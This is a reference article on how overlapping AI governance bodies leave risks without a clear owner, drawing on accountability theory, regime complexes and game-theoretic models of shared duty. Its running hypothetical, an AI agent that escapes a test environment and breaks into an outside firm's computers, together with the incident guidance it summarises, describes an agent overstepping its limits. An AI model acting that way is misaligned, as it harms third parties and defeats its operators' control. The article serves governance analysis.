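# Accountability gaps and diffusion of responsibility among overlapping AI governance bodies

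## What it means for a risk to have an owner, and who governs AI today

Many bodies govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but none governs all of it. Regulators enforce statutes, government institutes test models, committees of engineers write technical standards, companies coordinate through an industry forum, and international organisations adopt principles. Each body has a mandate, set by a law or a founding decision, that defines its tasks and their limits. These mandates developed separately, so they overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. An accountability gap arises when no body is responsible for something needed to keep a risk in check. Diffusion of responsibility can look similar from outside, but it arises when several parties could act and each does less because the others could. Both problems matter most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models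 at a given time, because an accident with such a model may spread across countries and industries that separate bodies oversee.

### One risk and four questions

Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, a model that can use software tools and carry out a long task with little supervision. The company gives it a hard problem inside a closed test environment. The agent finds a weakness in the environment, gets onto the internet and breaks into the computers of a firm that had no part in the test.

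In October 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Security Agency (NSA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It covers what the agencies call an "SI control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed and that breach limits the operator had set. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use in place of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, whereas in an SI control incident the AI system is the source, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. NSA (2026) gave moving sensitive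 data and exploiting software vulnerabilities as examples of what could happen, and singled out testing as a time to be prepared.

The federal guidance says the developer should watch for such an escape, but it does not require any agency to do so. All ten of its recommended practices are voluntary. The government's main testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of NIST. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include signing voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating whether their models pose risks to national security, such as cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The list does not include supervising how a company runs its own tests.

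European Union law comes closer to imposing a duty. The European Commission says the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to manage risks that include a model's autonomy and its use in agents. But Article 2(8), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts research, testing and development before market release, though not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission also describes research and development before release as outside the act. The escaped agent is hard to classify under this exemption, because the developer planned a laboratory test but the outside firm suffered a real intrusion. A developer that already uses the model in its own daily work probably has a weaker claim to the exemption, because on one reading it has put the model into service.

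Rights to information about incidents are just as uneven. The US agencies recommend that a developer tell the parties whose systems the agent compromised, meet any legal duty to report to CISA and law enforcement, and then, if it is willing, share the AI-specific details with CAISI and an NSA centre. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop in May, distinguishes information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated authority. For AI control incidents as such, the agencies ask for information sharing rather than incident reporting.

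A draft federal rule would require covered operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours. The rule was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). If the outside firm ran a power grid, the rule might well require it to report the break-in. Whether the AI developer would have to report anything depends on CISA's definition of covered organisations, which is not yet final. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission may request documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model under *Article 91* of the AI Act (European Commission edition).

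The developer can easily stop the agent, but anyone else would find it difficult. The US guidance advises developers to shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents, but CAISSI's listed tasks don't include the power to order either step. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though this wording suits a product on sale better than an internal experiment.

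The outside firm can try to sue the developer over the failure, but it is harder to name a public body that would have to answer for it. No federal agency was responsible for watching the test, so none failed at its own task. Parnes (2026) complained in a trade-press column, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the guidance leaves victims exposed. The column is opinion, but the complaint fits the guidance, which provides for notifying outsiders and gives them no agency to turn to.

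### The four-part test

These questions yield a definition. A risk has an owner when one body

- has a duty to watch the risk,
- has a right to the information it needs,
- has the power to act, and
- must answer to someone if it fails.

The test is this reference's own working tool. It is not a term of law, and a court would not recognise it.

An accountability gap exists when at least one of the four parts belongs to no body. In an intermediate case, every part belongs to some body, but no single body holds all four. For instance, one agency may collect incident reports while another can suspend a licence. This division can work, but only if the body with the information passes it to the body with the power to act, and someone must be accountable when that doesn't happen.

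The test applies to bodies that govern a risk, so the company that creates the risk does not count as its owner. A developer has more information and power than any regulator because it holds the logs and can switch the agent off. If that were enough for ownership, almost every AI risk would have an owner and the concept would no longer be useful.

A body can pass the test by holding all four parts and still be understaffed, slow or wrong. Ownership establishes who had the job, which people need to know before they can judge how well that body did it.

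### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Mark Bovens gives the requirement to "answer" a more exact meaning in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European governance. On his definition, an actor is accountable to a forum if it must tell the forum what it did and why, if the forum can question it and judge its answers, and if that judgement may have consequences for it. The actor may be an official or a whole agency, and the forum may be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

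Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include possible sanctions. Bovens includes them because without them an actor merely hands over information at no risk to itself. But he prefers the milder word "consequences", partly because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone yet often obtain redress. The forum that judges an actor need not impose the penalty itself, since a parliament, for example, can press a minister, who then presses the agency.

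This definition excludes several things that people call accountability. Transparency alone doesn't qualify, because a document may be published without any particular forum having the right to question its author. Consultation doesn't qualify either, because it gathers views before a decision, while accountability looks back at conduct. Control is broader than accountability, since a government can direct an agency through orders or budgets without the agency ever explaining itself. An AI company that publishes a safety report has been transparent, but whether it has been accountable depends on who can question the report and what happens if the answers are poor.

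A voluntary arrangement can qualify, because Bovens allows obligations to be informal or self-imposed, but the requirement for consequences is harder to meet. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside firms that evaluate their companies' safety practices, but according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the companies can limit the evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. Such an evaluator can ask questions and reach a judgement, but any consequence would have to come from somebody else who reads the judgement and has some power over the company, such as a customer, an investor or a regulator.

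Moral responsibility, the blame or credit a person deserves, is separate from accountability and needs no forum. An engineer who skipped a containment check is to blame for the escape even if nobody ever asks about it. A person can also be held accountable without being personally at fault. Under what Bovens calls hierarchical accountability, a minister takes the blame before parliament for mistakes by subordinates the minister may never have met.

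Legal liability means that a court can order someone to pay, stop or accept punishment. Bovens treats courts as one of at least five kinds of forum (the others are political, administrative, professional and social), and he considers legal accountability the least ambiguous because judges apply detailed standards. Liability is narrower than the fourth part of the ownership test, since a developer might compensate the outside firm in full without settling which public body should have foreseen the danger. Bovens also noted in 2007 that most European countries gave public bodies immunity from criminal prosecution.

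Bovens describes two difficulties that grow with the number of parties. The first is the problem of "many eyes", in which an agency answers to several forums with different standards and may satisfy one by disappointing another. The second is the problem of "many hands", where a forum cannot tell which of many contributors produced a decision. He lists four ways for a forum to cope: hold the organisation itself to account, hold its chief to account, hold any member to account for all, or apportion blame person by person. All four require an organisation with known boundaries. Half a dozen agencies that each did a little about a risk are not one organisation, and they may have no common chief to summon. A parliament can still call each agency separately, but it should expect each to say, perhaps truthfully, that another was responsible.

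### Three ways for nobody to act

When a risk goes unaddressed, the cause may be any of three failures.

Missing authority means no body has the legal power to act. For example, a government testing centre learns that an unreleased model has twice left its test environment and asks the developer to suspend the tests. The developer refuses, and no law allows the centre or anyone else to force it to.

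Unused authority is a power that a body has but does not use. For example, a regulator might have the power to demand a company's incident logs. It reads in a newspaper that the company's AI agent entered a bank's network but does not demand the logs, and some months later another of the company's agents does the same thing.

"Unclear lead" means that several bodies could act but none was designated to act first. For example, if an AI agent copies customer records from an electricity supplier, the privacy regulator, the energy regulator and the cybersecurity agency could each open an inquiry. While each waits to hear from the others, the developer's logs pass their deletion date.

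Missing authority, unused authority and an unclear lead all look like silence to the public, but their remedies have little in common. Missing authority calls for legislation. A regulator that doesn't use its existing powers won't be helped by new ones, but it may need a firm duty to act, more money, or tougher questions from parliament. When the lead is unclear, the simplest remedy may be a one-page agreement on which body acts first.

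Missing authority, unused authority and an unclear lead also require different evidence. A lawyer can often establish that authority is missing by reading the statutes. To show that a body had authority but didn't use it, an investigator has to find out what the body knew and when. Uncertainty over which agency leads shows up, if at all, in correspondence between the agencies, which outsiders seldom see until an inquiry publishes it.

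In real cases, it can be unclear whether a regulator lacked the power to act or had it and didn't use it. For example, Article 2(8) of the AI Act may leave a regulator unsure whether the act covers an escaped test agent, and the regulator may hold back out of honest doubt or because the doubt is convenient. Observers could then disagree about whether it had the power until a court decides what the article covers.

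### Two kinds of overlap

A regime complex is a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one issue with no hierarchy among them. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applied the term to AI and predicted a regime complex rather than a single world agency. Its fullest comparison is with climate policy, where treaties, a scientific panel, funds, development banks and coalitions of cities all work on the problem and none has authority over the rest. Under such an arrangement, different institutions can make progress on different parts of the problem, small groups of willing states can act without waiting for everyone, and cooperation can begin before any treaty exists. The paper also notes that, without central coordination, the institutions can contradict or duplicate each other and leave gaps, governments become harder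 to hold to account, and a state that dislikes one forum can turn to another.

Multilevel governance means that local, national, regional and international bodies share authority over one matter, and the EU is the usual example. The law firm Orrick (2024) described the AI Act as leaving most investigations and enforcement to national market surveillance authorities, while giving the Commission exclusive jurisdiction over the rules for general-purpose models. That account describes the original design and predates amendments of July 2026, so some details may have changed. Unlike a regime complex, a multilevel system often has a ranking of laws. EU law prevails over conflicting national law, and in the United States a valid federal statute can displace a state one. This ranking determines which rule applies when two conflict, but not which office should respond when an agent built on one company's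 model, inside a second company's product, breaks into a third company's network.

### The main bodies in late 2026

The names of AI governance bodies change quickly. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary announced plans to turn the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). The centre has since become CAISSI, and its officials now report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. It began without a statute. In June a House committee took an early step in Congress towards changing that by approving a bill that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025. The international network of such institutes also dropped "safety" from its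 name, and NIST now lists it as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

The EU AI Act defines the AI Office as a function of the European Commission, though it sounds like an independent regulator. Under the same definition, any reference to the Office is a reference to the Commission (text reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Commission is therefore accountable for what the Office does.

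| Body | Legal basis | Can it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | AI Act; Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 | Yes: providers of general-purpose models, through the Commission |
| National authorities in EU member states | AI Act; EU Regulation 2019/1020 on market surveillance | Yes: companies that supply or use AI systems covered by the act |
| CAISSI (United States) | Decision of the Commerce Secretary; bill for a statutory basis at committee stage in June 2026 | No |
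| UK AI Security Institute | Part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; no statute of its own | No |
| US states | State statutes, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) | Yes: large frontier developers, mostly on safety plans and incident reports |
| ISO and IEC (joint committee SC 42) | Rules of two private international standards organisations | No, unless a law or contract adopts a standard |
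| CEN and CENELEC (joint committee JTC 21) | Commission request under EU standardisation law | Indirectly: following an officially cited standard creates a presumption of compliance with the AI Act |
| Frontier Model Forum | Non-profit association of AI companies | Members only, by agreement |
| OECD | Treaty of 1960; its AI Principles are a recommendation | No, as regards AI |
| G7 | No treaty; its Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers is voluntary | No |
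| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue on AI Governance | General Assembly resolution 79/325 of 2025 | No |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science | Cooperation among governments; no treaty | No |

Most of these bodies cannot compel anyone to act. The two national testing institutes have technical staff to examine frontier models, but they rely on the developers' consent. Some of the others influence conduct. A UN panel can change what governments believe, and a company may follow an ISO standard because its customers insist on it. Such influence can reduce a risk, but a body with no other power cannot own a risk under the four-part test.

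The table also leaves out regulators whose powers are older than modern AI, such as consumer-protection agencies, data-protection authorities, financial supervisors and public prosecutors. Several of them might be able to act against the company in the opening example under general laws on unfair practices, personal data or computer intrusion. Whether they do depends largely on how each interprets its mandate.

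## Theories of why many regulators can leave a risk to no one, and why they may not

Long before AI, scholars studying mostly pollution, policing and public transport disagreed about whether regulators that share a problem are more likely to neglect it. Some hold that each additional regulator weakens the others' reasons to act. Others hold that several regulators protect the public better than one, because one may catch another's mistakes.

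### The regulatory commons

William Buzbee, an American legal scholar, argued in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003) that regulators who share a problem do too little about it. He started from the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains the full value of an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage. Regulators face the reverse incentive, because each would bear the full burden of tackling the problem and receive only a fraction of the benefit.

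The argument begins with the number of potential regulators. Urban sprawl, one of Buzbee's main examples, depends on local zoning, road building, tax rules and pollution law, so officials at every level of government have some influence over it. But none of their jurisdictions matches the extent of the harm. A town that limits building on its own land may push developers into the next town and still get the traffic. Each official can truthfully say that acting alone would not solve the problem.

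The regulator that acts first also takes on most of the burden. It has to learn a new subject, assign staff, face opposition from the people it regulates and perhaps defend itself in court. If it succeeds, much of the benefit goes to people outside its area and other officials share the credit, but if it fails, it alone is clearly to blame. Doing nothing is easier, because voters and campaigners don't know whom to press, and any official they do reach can point to somebody better placed to act. Each regulator therefore waits for another to act, even if they all agree that one of them should.

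The same reasoning applies to the AI agent that copied an electricity supplier's customer records. To investigate properly, the energy regulator would need staff who can read an AI developer's logs. Its findings would protect banks and hospitals as much as power companies, but it would pay for the investigation from a budget meant for energy.

If Buzbee is right, neglect should become more common as potential regulators multiply and as their jurisdictions fit the harm less well, and less common when one of them is named the lead. The theory would be in doubt if risks with a single clear regulator went unaddressed just as often, or if there were many cases in which several regulators had the power to act, none was the designated lead, and one acted early anyway. Individual examples can't show whether the theory is right, because most problems in a modern state, including those that governments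 handle well, have several potential regulators.

Having many regulators also doesn't by itself produce inaction. Agencies often compete for a new subject that promises money and prestige, so Buzbee's argument depends as much on agencies getting little credit for acting as on how many of them there are. Preventing a catastrophe probably earns little credit, since few voters thank an agency for an accident that didn't happen.

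### The problem of many hands

Buzbee's theory explains why regulators hold back before a disaster, while the political theorist Dennis Thompson asked whom citizens can blame afterwards. The problem of many hands, which Bovens later applied to accountability forums, comes from Thompson's (1980) work on the moral responsibility of public officials. People usually respond to the problem by blaming the person at the top or the whole organisation, but Thompson thought both answers distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each official by what that official had caused, and to excuse those who acted under compulsion or in ignorance.

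Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argued that this approach applies to more cases than people expect. Investigators may well be able to find out who skipped the usual precautions when drilling a well, even if no one person caused the whole oil spill. An executive can't plead ignorance of a subordinate's exact mistake if mistakes of that kind are common enough that any competent manager would guard against them. Thompson conceded, though, that the blame individuals deserve may add up to much less than the harm.

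One of Thompson's cases was the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, in which an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil. Several agencies oversaw the drilling and none had overall authority, which he believed probably contributed to the disaster. The case is weaker evidence for diffusion of responsibility than it appears, because the principal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had authority it did not use. By Thompson's own account, it granted so many exceptions and overlooked so many violations that its officials may deserve as much blame as many people at BP. The agency also had to promote the industry it regulated, a conflict that would have existed even if it had been the only regulator.

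Thompson admitted that his remedy was ironic, because it adds more people to a problem of many hands. He wanted investigators to separate personal mistakes from defects in an organisation's design, and governments to then appoint named overseers to monitor the design and fix it or recommend changes. His reasoning closely matches the four-part test of ownership. Knowledge of a defect and the power to correct it often lay with different people. An overseer has a duty to bring the two together, and the public knows whom to blame if the overseer fails.

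For offshore drilling, he favoured a citizens' advisory council alongside the regulator, with rules on joint meetings and on which body takes priority in a conflict. Without those rules, a new overseer could make the original confusion worse. Putting a higher authority above both bodies creates a different problem, because someone then has to oversee that authority.

Inquiries can make this redesign harder. The 9/11 Commission chose not to blame individuals and wrote instead of a "failure of imagination". Thompson complained that readers of its report could not tell which offices needed to change.

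### Rules without a ranking

When it is unclear which national agency should lead, a legislature can name one, but no legislature stands above international bodies. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), a study of the rules on who owns seeds and plant genes, Raustiala and Victor coined the term "regime complex" for overlapping international bodies with no authority above them. They found five international regimes: a treaty on plant breeders' rights, agreements under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, a network of crop research centres with its own gene banks, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, and the Convention on Biological Diversity. A deal reached in one did not automatically apply in the others or override their decisions.

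Raustiala and Victor expected that existing rules in such a system would limit what negotiators could write next. They also expected states to engage in forum shopping, which means taking a matter to whichever body suits them best. The rules would contradict each other where two regimes met. Because diplomats could not resolve every contradiction in advance, they would adopt broad wording and leave the details to the officials who carried out the rules.

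Efforts to avoid conflict between rules can lead to neglect. Negotiators often write "savings clauses", which mark the boundary between agreements so that they don't conflict. If each of several agreements leaves the same matter to the others, none of them covers it. Broad wording has a similar effect when every body reads its own mandate narrowly.

The history of plant genes ran in the opposite direction. For centuries nobody owned them and anyone could use them. Once biotechnology made them more valuable, seed and drug companies demanded patents, states rich in wild plants asserted sovereignty, and claims spread from one forum to another. The bodies got involved because there was something to gain. A duty to prevent AI accidents brings expenses and no royalties, so the plant case gives little reason to expect that bodies will be as eager to take it on.

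Later work on regime complexes is more mixed. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), Robert Keohane and David Victor argued that a loose set of climate institutions could adapt better than one comprehensive treaty, though they included accountability among the standards such a set should meet. In their review of the field, *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (2018), Karen Alter and Kal Raustiala treated overlap as the normal state of international law, since states find it easier to add an institution than to replace one, and reported continuing disagreement about its effects. Forum shopping tends to favour governments that can afford staff in several places, but weaker states sometimes use it too.

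Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks's *Unraveling the Central State, but How?* (2003) distinguishes two types of multilevel governance. Type I consists of general-purpose governments at a few stable levels, such as a town, a state and a federation, with each citizen belonging to one at each level. Type II consists of special-purpose bodies with overlapping memberships and territories, as many as the tasks require. In AI governance, the EU and its member states are close to Type I, while the Frontier Model Forum, the ISO committee on AI and the network of testing institutes look like Type II. A general-purpose government can take up a risk that nobody foresaw, but a special-purpose body may have no mandate for it, and citizens may have no higher level to complain to.

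In *Problems of Democratic Accountability in Network and Multilevel Governance* (2007), Yannis Papadopoulos gave several reasons why such arrangements escape democratic control. Outsiders can't easily see who decided what, elected representatives seldom take part, and participants answer mainly to their peers. Julia Black, in a 2008 article on polycentric regulation (regulation with many centres and no single one in charge), described a difficulty much like the one Bovens calls "many eyes".

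Both critiques concern the fourth part of ownership, the need to answer to someone. A body can watch a risk closely and still be unaccountable, so the critiques can be correct even where nobody has neglected a risk.

### The case for overlap

Martin Landau gave the classic reply in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Engineers duplicate parts on purpose, so that the failure of one doesn't bring down the whole machine, and Landau saw no reason why government should be different, though administrative reformers usually regard two agencies with the same task as waste. The benefit depends on the agencies failing for different reasons. In *Parallel Systems* (1985), Jonathan Bendor tested the idea on public transport agencies in American cities and argued that rivalry between agencies could also help elected officials by giving them a second source of information.

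Buzbee's argument targets the weak point in Landau's analogy. A brake works just as well when the car has a spare, but an official who knows that another agency is watching may watch less. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much a regulator relaxes when it knows it has a backup.

Elinor Ostrom challenged a different step in the argument, the assumption that whoever acts first does so mostly for other people's benefit. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police departments in American metropolitan areas and found that small departments usually patrolled neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, though specialised work such as crime laboratories often benefited from scale. In a 2010 paper on climate change she argued that cities, regions and firms need not wait for a global treaty, because cutting emissions often brings local gains such as cleaner air. She also listed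 free riding and inconsistent policies among the difficulties of having many centres of decision-making.

Her findings apply only partly to AI. A state that requires developers to report incidents gets early warning for its own residents. But if the risk is an agent that could attack computers anywhere, those residents get only a small share of the benefit. Testing frontier models also looks more like laboratory work than neighbourhood patrol, because it needs scarce experts and expensive equipment.

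Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), took overlap as a fact of American law and asked how agencies could manage it. They described duties to consult, written agreements between agencies, joint rules and direction from the White House. In one of their examples, an environmental agency and a road safety agency issued joint standards for vehicle emissions and fuel economy. These tools directly address uncertainty about which agency should lead. They require that the agencies want to cooperate or that someone above them can insist on it, so they are easier to use inside one government than among the international bodies that Raustiala and Victor studied.

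### The argument about a central AI body

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp applied the dispute to AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020), drawing on the history of other international regimes. They thought a central body would carry more political weight, leave less room for forum shopping, and spare poorer countries the expense of attending many separate meetings. But it could also take years to create, adapt poorly when the technology changed, and have to choose between strict rules with few members and weak rules with many. They concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, and advised closely monitoring how the existing institutions developed.

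Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, argued more firmly against centralisation. They called the existing arrangement a "weak" regime complex because its members mostly work in isolation. This isolation is sometimes harmless, since diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons have little need to coordinate with a committee on risk management for businesses. It does more damage where mandates overlap. At least four international bodies write AI standards, which lets companies choose among them. Voluntary commitments can also have little effect. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, yet fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to put its policy tools into use, and the rest faced no consequences.

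Several people had proposed a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes. Roberts and colleagues doubted that the model would transfer. Nuclear technology depends on materials that pass through a few physical bottlenecks, whereas AI is more dispersed. Governments also disagree about which AI harms count. An AI agency would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but gained substantive powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, when governments broadly agreed that nuclear weapons threatened human survival. Roberts and colleagues found no such agreement about AI.

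It recommended strengthening existing bodies through common targets, better information-sharing, partnerships and ways to resolve conflicts. In the meantime, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) could provide expert guidance, ideally on projects delegated by the more representative G20.

Roberts and colleagues admitted that participants in a regime complex may shirk responsibility or break their promises, as governments and companies have done over climate change. They replied that the boldest climate pledges have also been the most credible, and that many actors are willing to lead on AI. This reply doesn't quite meet the objection, because enthusiasm for some parts of AI governance does little about a risk that nobody wants to take on. Conflict resolution doesn't help much either, because it settles disputes between bodies that both claim a matter. Their advice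 that institutions should agree on their remits comes closer to closing a gap, but they gave higher priority to common goals set by an expert body.

The Carnegie Endowment proposed dividing the work by function: scientific understanding, norms and standards, sharing AI's benefits, and collective security. It cited cyberspace as a warning of how far disagreement among major powers can fragment a field, and urged governments to negotiate shared principles early. But shared principles don't determine which body must respond when an AI agent escapes. Carnegie's paper also called for international backstops in case governments can't or won't regulate, which is much closer to Landau's idea of a spare part.

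Luciano Floridi, a co-author of the 2024 paper, was more pessimistic in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026). He accepted that overlap can encourage experiments and provide redundancy, but only if the institutions interact enough to settle their mandates and keep their rules consistent. In AI, he argued, such interaction has barely begun, and no body has the jurisdiction or the capacity to coordinate the rest. A UN web page lists and describes AI initiatives but does not rank them.

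Floridi's main concern was the declarations from international summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each announced urgency, none was binding, and in his view each new one carried less weight than the last. Worse, they can create a false sense of security that weakens public demand for real regulation. This adds to Buzbee's account, in which citizens don't know whom to press, because people who believe somebody is already regulating AI may not press anyone.

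Floridi suggested four signs that a voluntary text is on its way to becoming binding law:

- it has an expiry date or a review mechanism,
- it is explicitly a preparation for a binding instrument, with a timetable,
- it gives specific responsibilities to identifiable actors, and
- it requires some monitoring or reporting.

He judged by these signs that the summit declarations and UNESCO's recommendation were mostly substitutes for law. He thought only the OECD's principles, which are backed by a system of peer review, arguably passed.

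He also said he would be proved wrong by evidence that successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely. The EU's AI Act is an awkward case for him because, as he acknowledged, this binding law drew on earlier voluntary principles. He answers that European soft law became binding under conditions mostly missing at the global level, such as a dominant regulator. That is plausible, since the EU already had a legislature and courts. If he is right, voluntary texts may do less harm than he fears where an institution can turn them into law.

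Floridi doubted that AI governance merely needs time to consolidate, as nuclear governance did over decades, because AI changes within months and the states and companies best placed to bring order benefit most from its absence. Roberts and colleagues would presumably answer that the same states and companies would block or capture a central body.

### What each side would expect to see

The two camps make different predictions about how regulators behave, and investigators could check several of them.

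| Event | If shared jurisdiction breeds neglect | If overlap works as insurance |
|---|---|---|
| A new risk appears within several mandates | Long delay; bodies refer the matter to one another | At least one body acts early without an instruction |
| One regulator fails or withdraws | The others stay out | Another steps in |
| A second regulator gains the same power | The first does fewer inspections | The first does as many as before, or more |
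| A government names a lead | Action follows where there was none | Little changes, or independent checks decline |
| A company moves to a more lenient forum | It escapes scrutiny | A stricter body still catches it |

A test would have to account for how much work a precaution takes. An agency may send a warning letter about a risk that it would never spend a year investigating, so overlap could work well for precautions that take little work but badly for more demanding ones. The test would also have to account for how much of the problem each regulator can handle. Landau's spare parts are a good comparison for two regulators that can each handle all of it, but ten that can each handle only a tenth are closer to Buzbee's commons.

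The available record also overrepresents the failures of overlap. When a second agency catches a danger the first one missed, there is no disaster and usually no inquiry, so successes are harder to find. A fair comparison would need to cover near misses as well as disasters, including when each body learned of the danger and what it did next.

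## Models of shared duty, backup and joint approval

Michael Ting pointed out in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) that earlier work on backup agencies treated each agency's behaviour as fixed, which left out the temptation to let another agency do the work. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can include that temptation.

### When any one body could act

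The simplest model of the problem is the volunteer's dilemma, which *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) connected to diffusion of responsibility. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) illustrates it with a group of prisoners. All of them will serve ten years unless at least one confesses, in which case whoever confesses serves one year and the rest go free. Each prisoner would rather confess than have nobody confess, but would much prefer that someone else did it.

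Suppose that N regulators each learn of a dangerous flaw in an AI system. Any one of them could fix it alone, at the same cost c in money, staff and political trouble. If none does, each loses L, which is larger than c. They decide at the same time, without talking to each other.

Acting is the better choice if all the others stay passive, and a waste if anyone else acts. Because the bodies are identical, it is natural to look for an equilibrium (a pattern in which no body could do better by changing only its own behaviour) where each stays passive with the same probability, q. A body that acts loses c for certain. A body that stays passive loses L only if the other N − 1 bodies are passive too, so its expected loss is L × q^(N−1). If one of these losses were smaller, every body would make the same choice. They must therefore be equal:

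c = L × q^(N−1), which gives q = (c/L)^(1/(N−1)).

The probability that nobody acts is q multiplied by itself N times, or (c/L)^(N/(N−1)). In the prison story c/L is 0.1, which produces these results:

| Number of bodies | Chance that a given body stays passive | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 56% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% |

A single body always acts, because c is less than L. As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts rises towards c/L, here 10%, but never reaches it. Most of the increase comes from the first few additional bodies. When Archetti set c/L at 0.3, the chance of inaction was 9% with two players, 26% with ten and 29% with fifty.

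L counts only the harm that the agency itself suffers, perhaps a hostile hearing and a smaller budget, so this ceiling can be high even though an investigation costs very little compared with the harm of a catastrophe. If L is less than c, the agency won't act even when it is the only one that could. Its failure is then one of unused authority, and naming it the lead would not help unless the appointment also changed what it stood to lose.

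The equilibrium is wasteful as well as risky. With five bodies, an average of 2.2 act when one would be enough. Each body's expected loss is c, the same as if it acted every time, so it gains nothing from having the others there. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments generally confirm that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but typically don't find that larger groups fail more often.

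### The case for naming one body

The game also has N equilibria in which one known body always acts and the others never do. If the energy regulator is certain to act, the privacy regulator would waste its money by acting too. If the others are certain not to act, the energy regulator loses less by acting than by letting the flaw cause harm, so neither regulator has a reason to change. The chance that no one acts falls to zero, and the combined cost with five bodies falls from 5c to c.

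This is the formal argument for naming an owner. The appointment need not change anyone's costs or powers, because it works by changing what each body expects the others to do. Diekmann (1993) noted that players usually can't reach an equilibrium in which one player does the job without coordination. Each would rather another player did it, and nothing in the game itself singles one out, but a statute or a rota can. Archetti gives the example of Florida scrub jays, which take turns watching for predators with little overlap between shifts.

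Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, analysed a version of this dilemma in which players volunteer anonymously and only one volunteer has to do the work. The chance that nobody volunteers still rises with the number of players. A government that asks ten agencies for offers, planning to pick one, may therefore receive none. Naming the agency beforehand avoids this problem.

### Backup and shared blind spots

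The volunteer's dilemma assumes that a body that acts always succeeds. Real monitors miss problems even when they try, which is why Landau and Bendor defended duplication. If three monitors each miss 20% of problems and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same problem 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

Monitors that use the same tests or rely on the same company's data will share some mistakes. Suppose that three monitors each miss 20% of problems, and that 5 of those 20 percentage points are a blind spot common to all three. Each monitor then misses 15/95, or about 15.8%, of the remaining problems. All three miss 5% of problems because of the blind spot and another 0.4% by coincidence, about 5.4% in total. That is nearly seven times the 0.8% that three independent monitors would all miss, even though each monitor still misses only 20% on its own. Adding more monitors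 with the same blind spot could not bring the total below 5%.

Different kinds of monitor would help more than duplicates of one kind. *Unpacking the Various Meanings of Redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) distinguishes identical units that duplicate one another from different units with the same mission, such as the bombers, submarines and land-based missiles that carry American nuclear weapons. A testing institute and a body that collects reports from the public are less likely to miss the same problems than two institutes running the same tests.

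If a fully attentive monitor misses 20% of problems, as in this calculation, two less attentive monitors working independently would do worse than that one only if each missed more than about 45%. With three, each would have to miss more than about 58%.

### Sagan's redundancy problem

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could reduce security. He gave three reasons, quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*.

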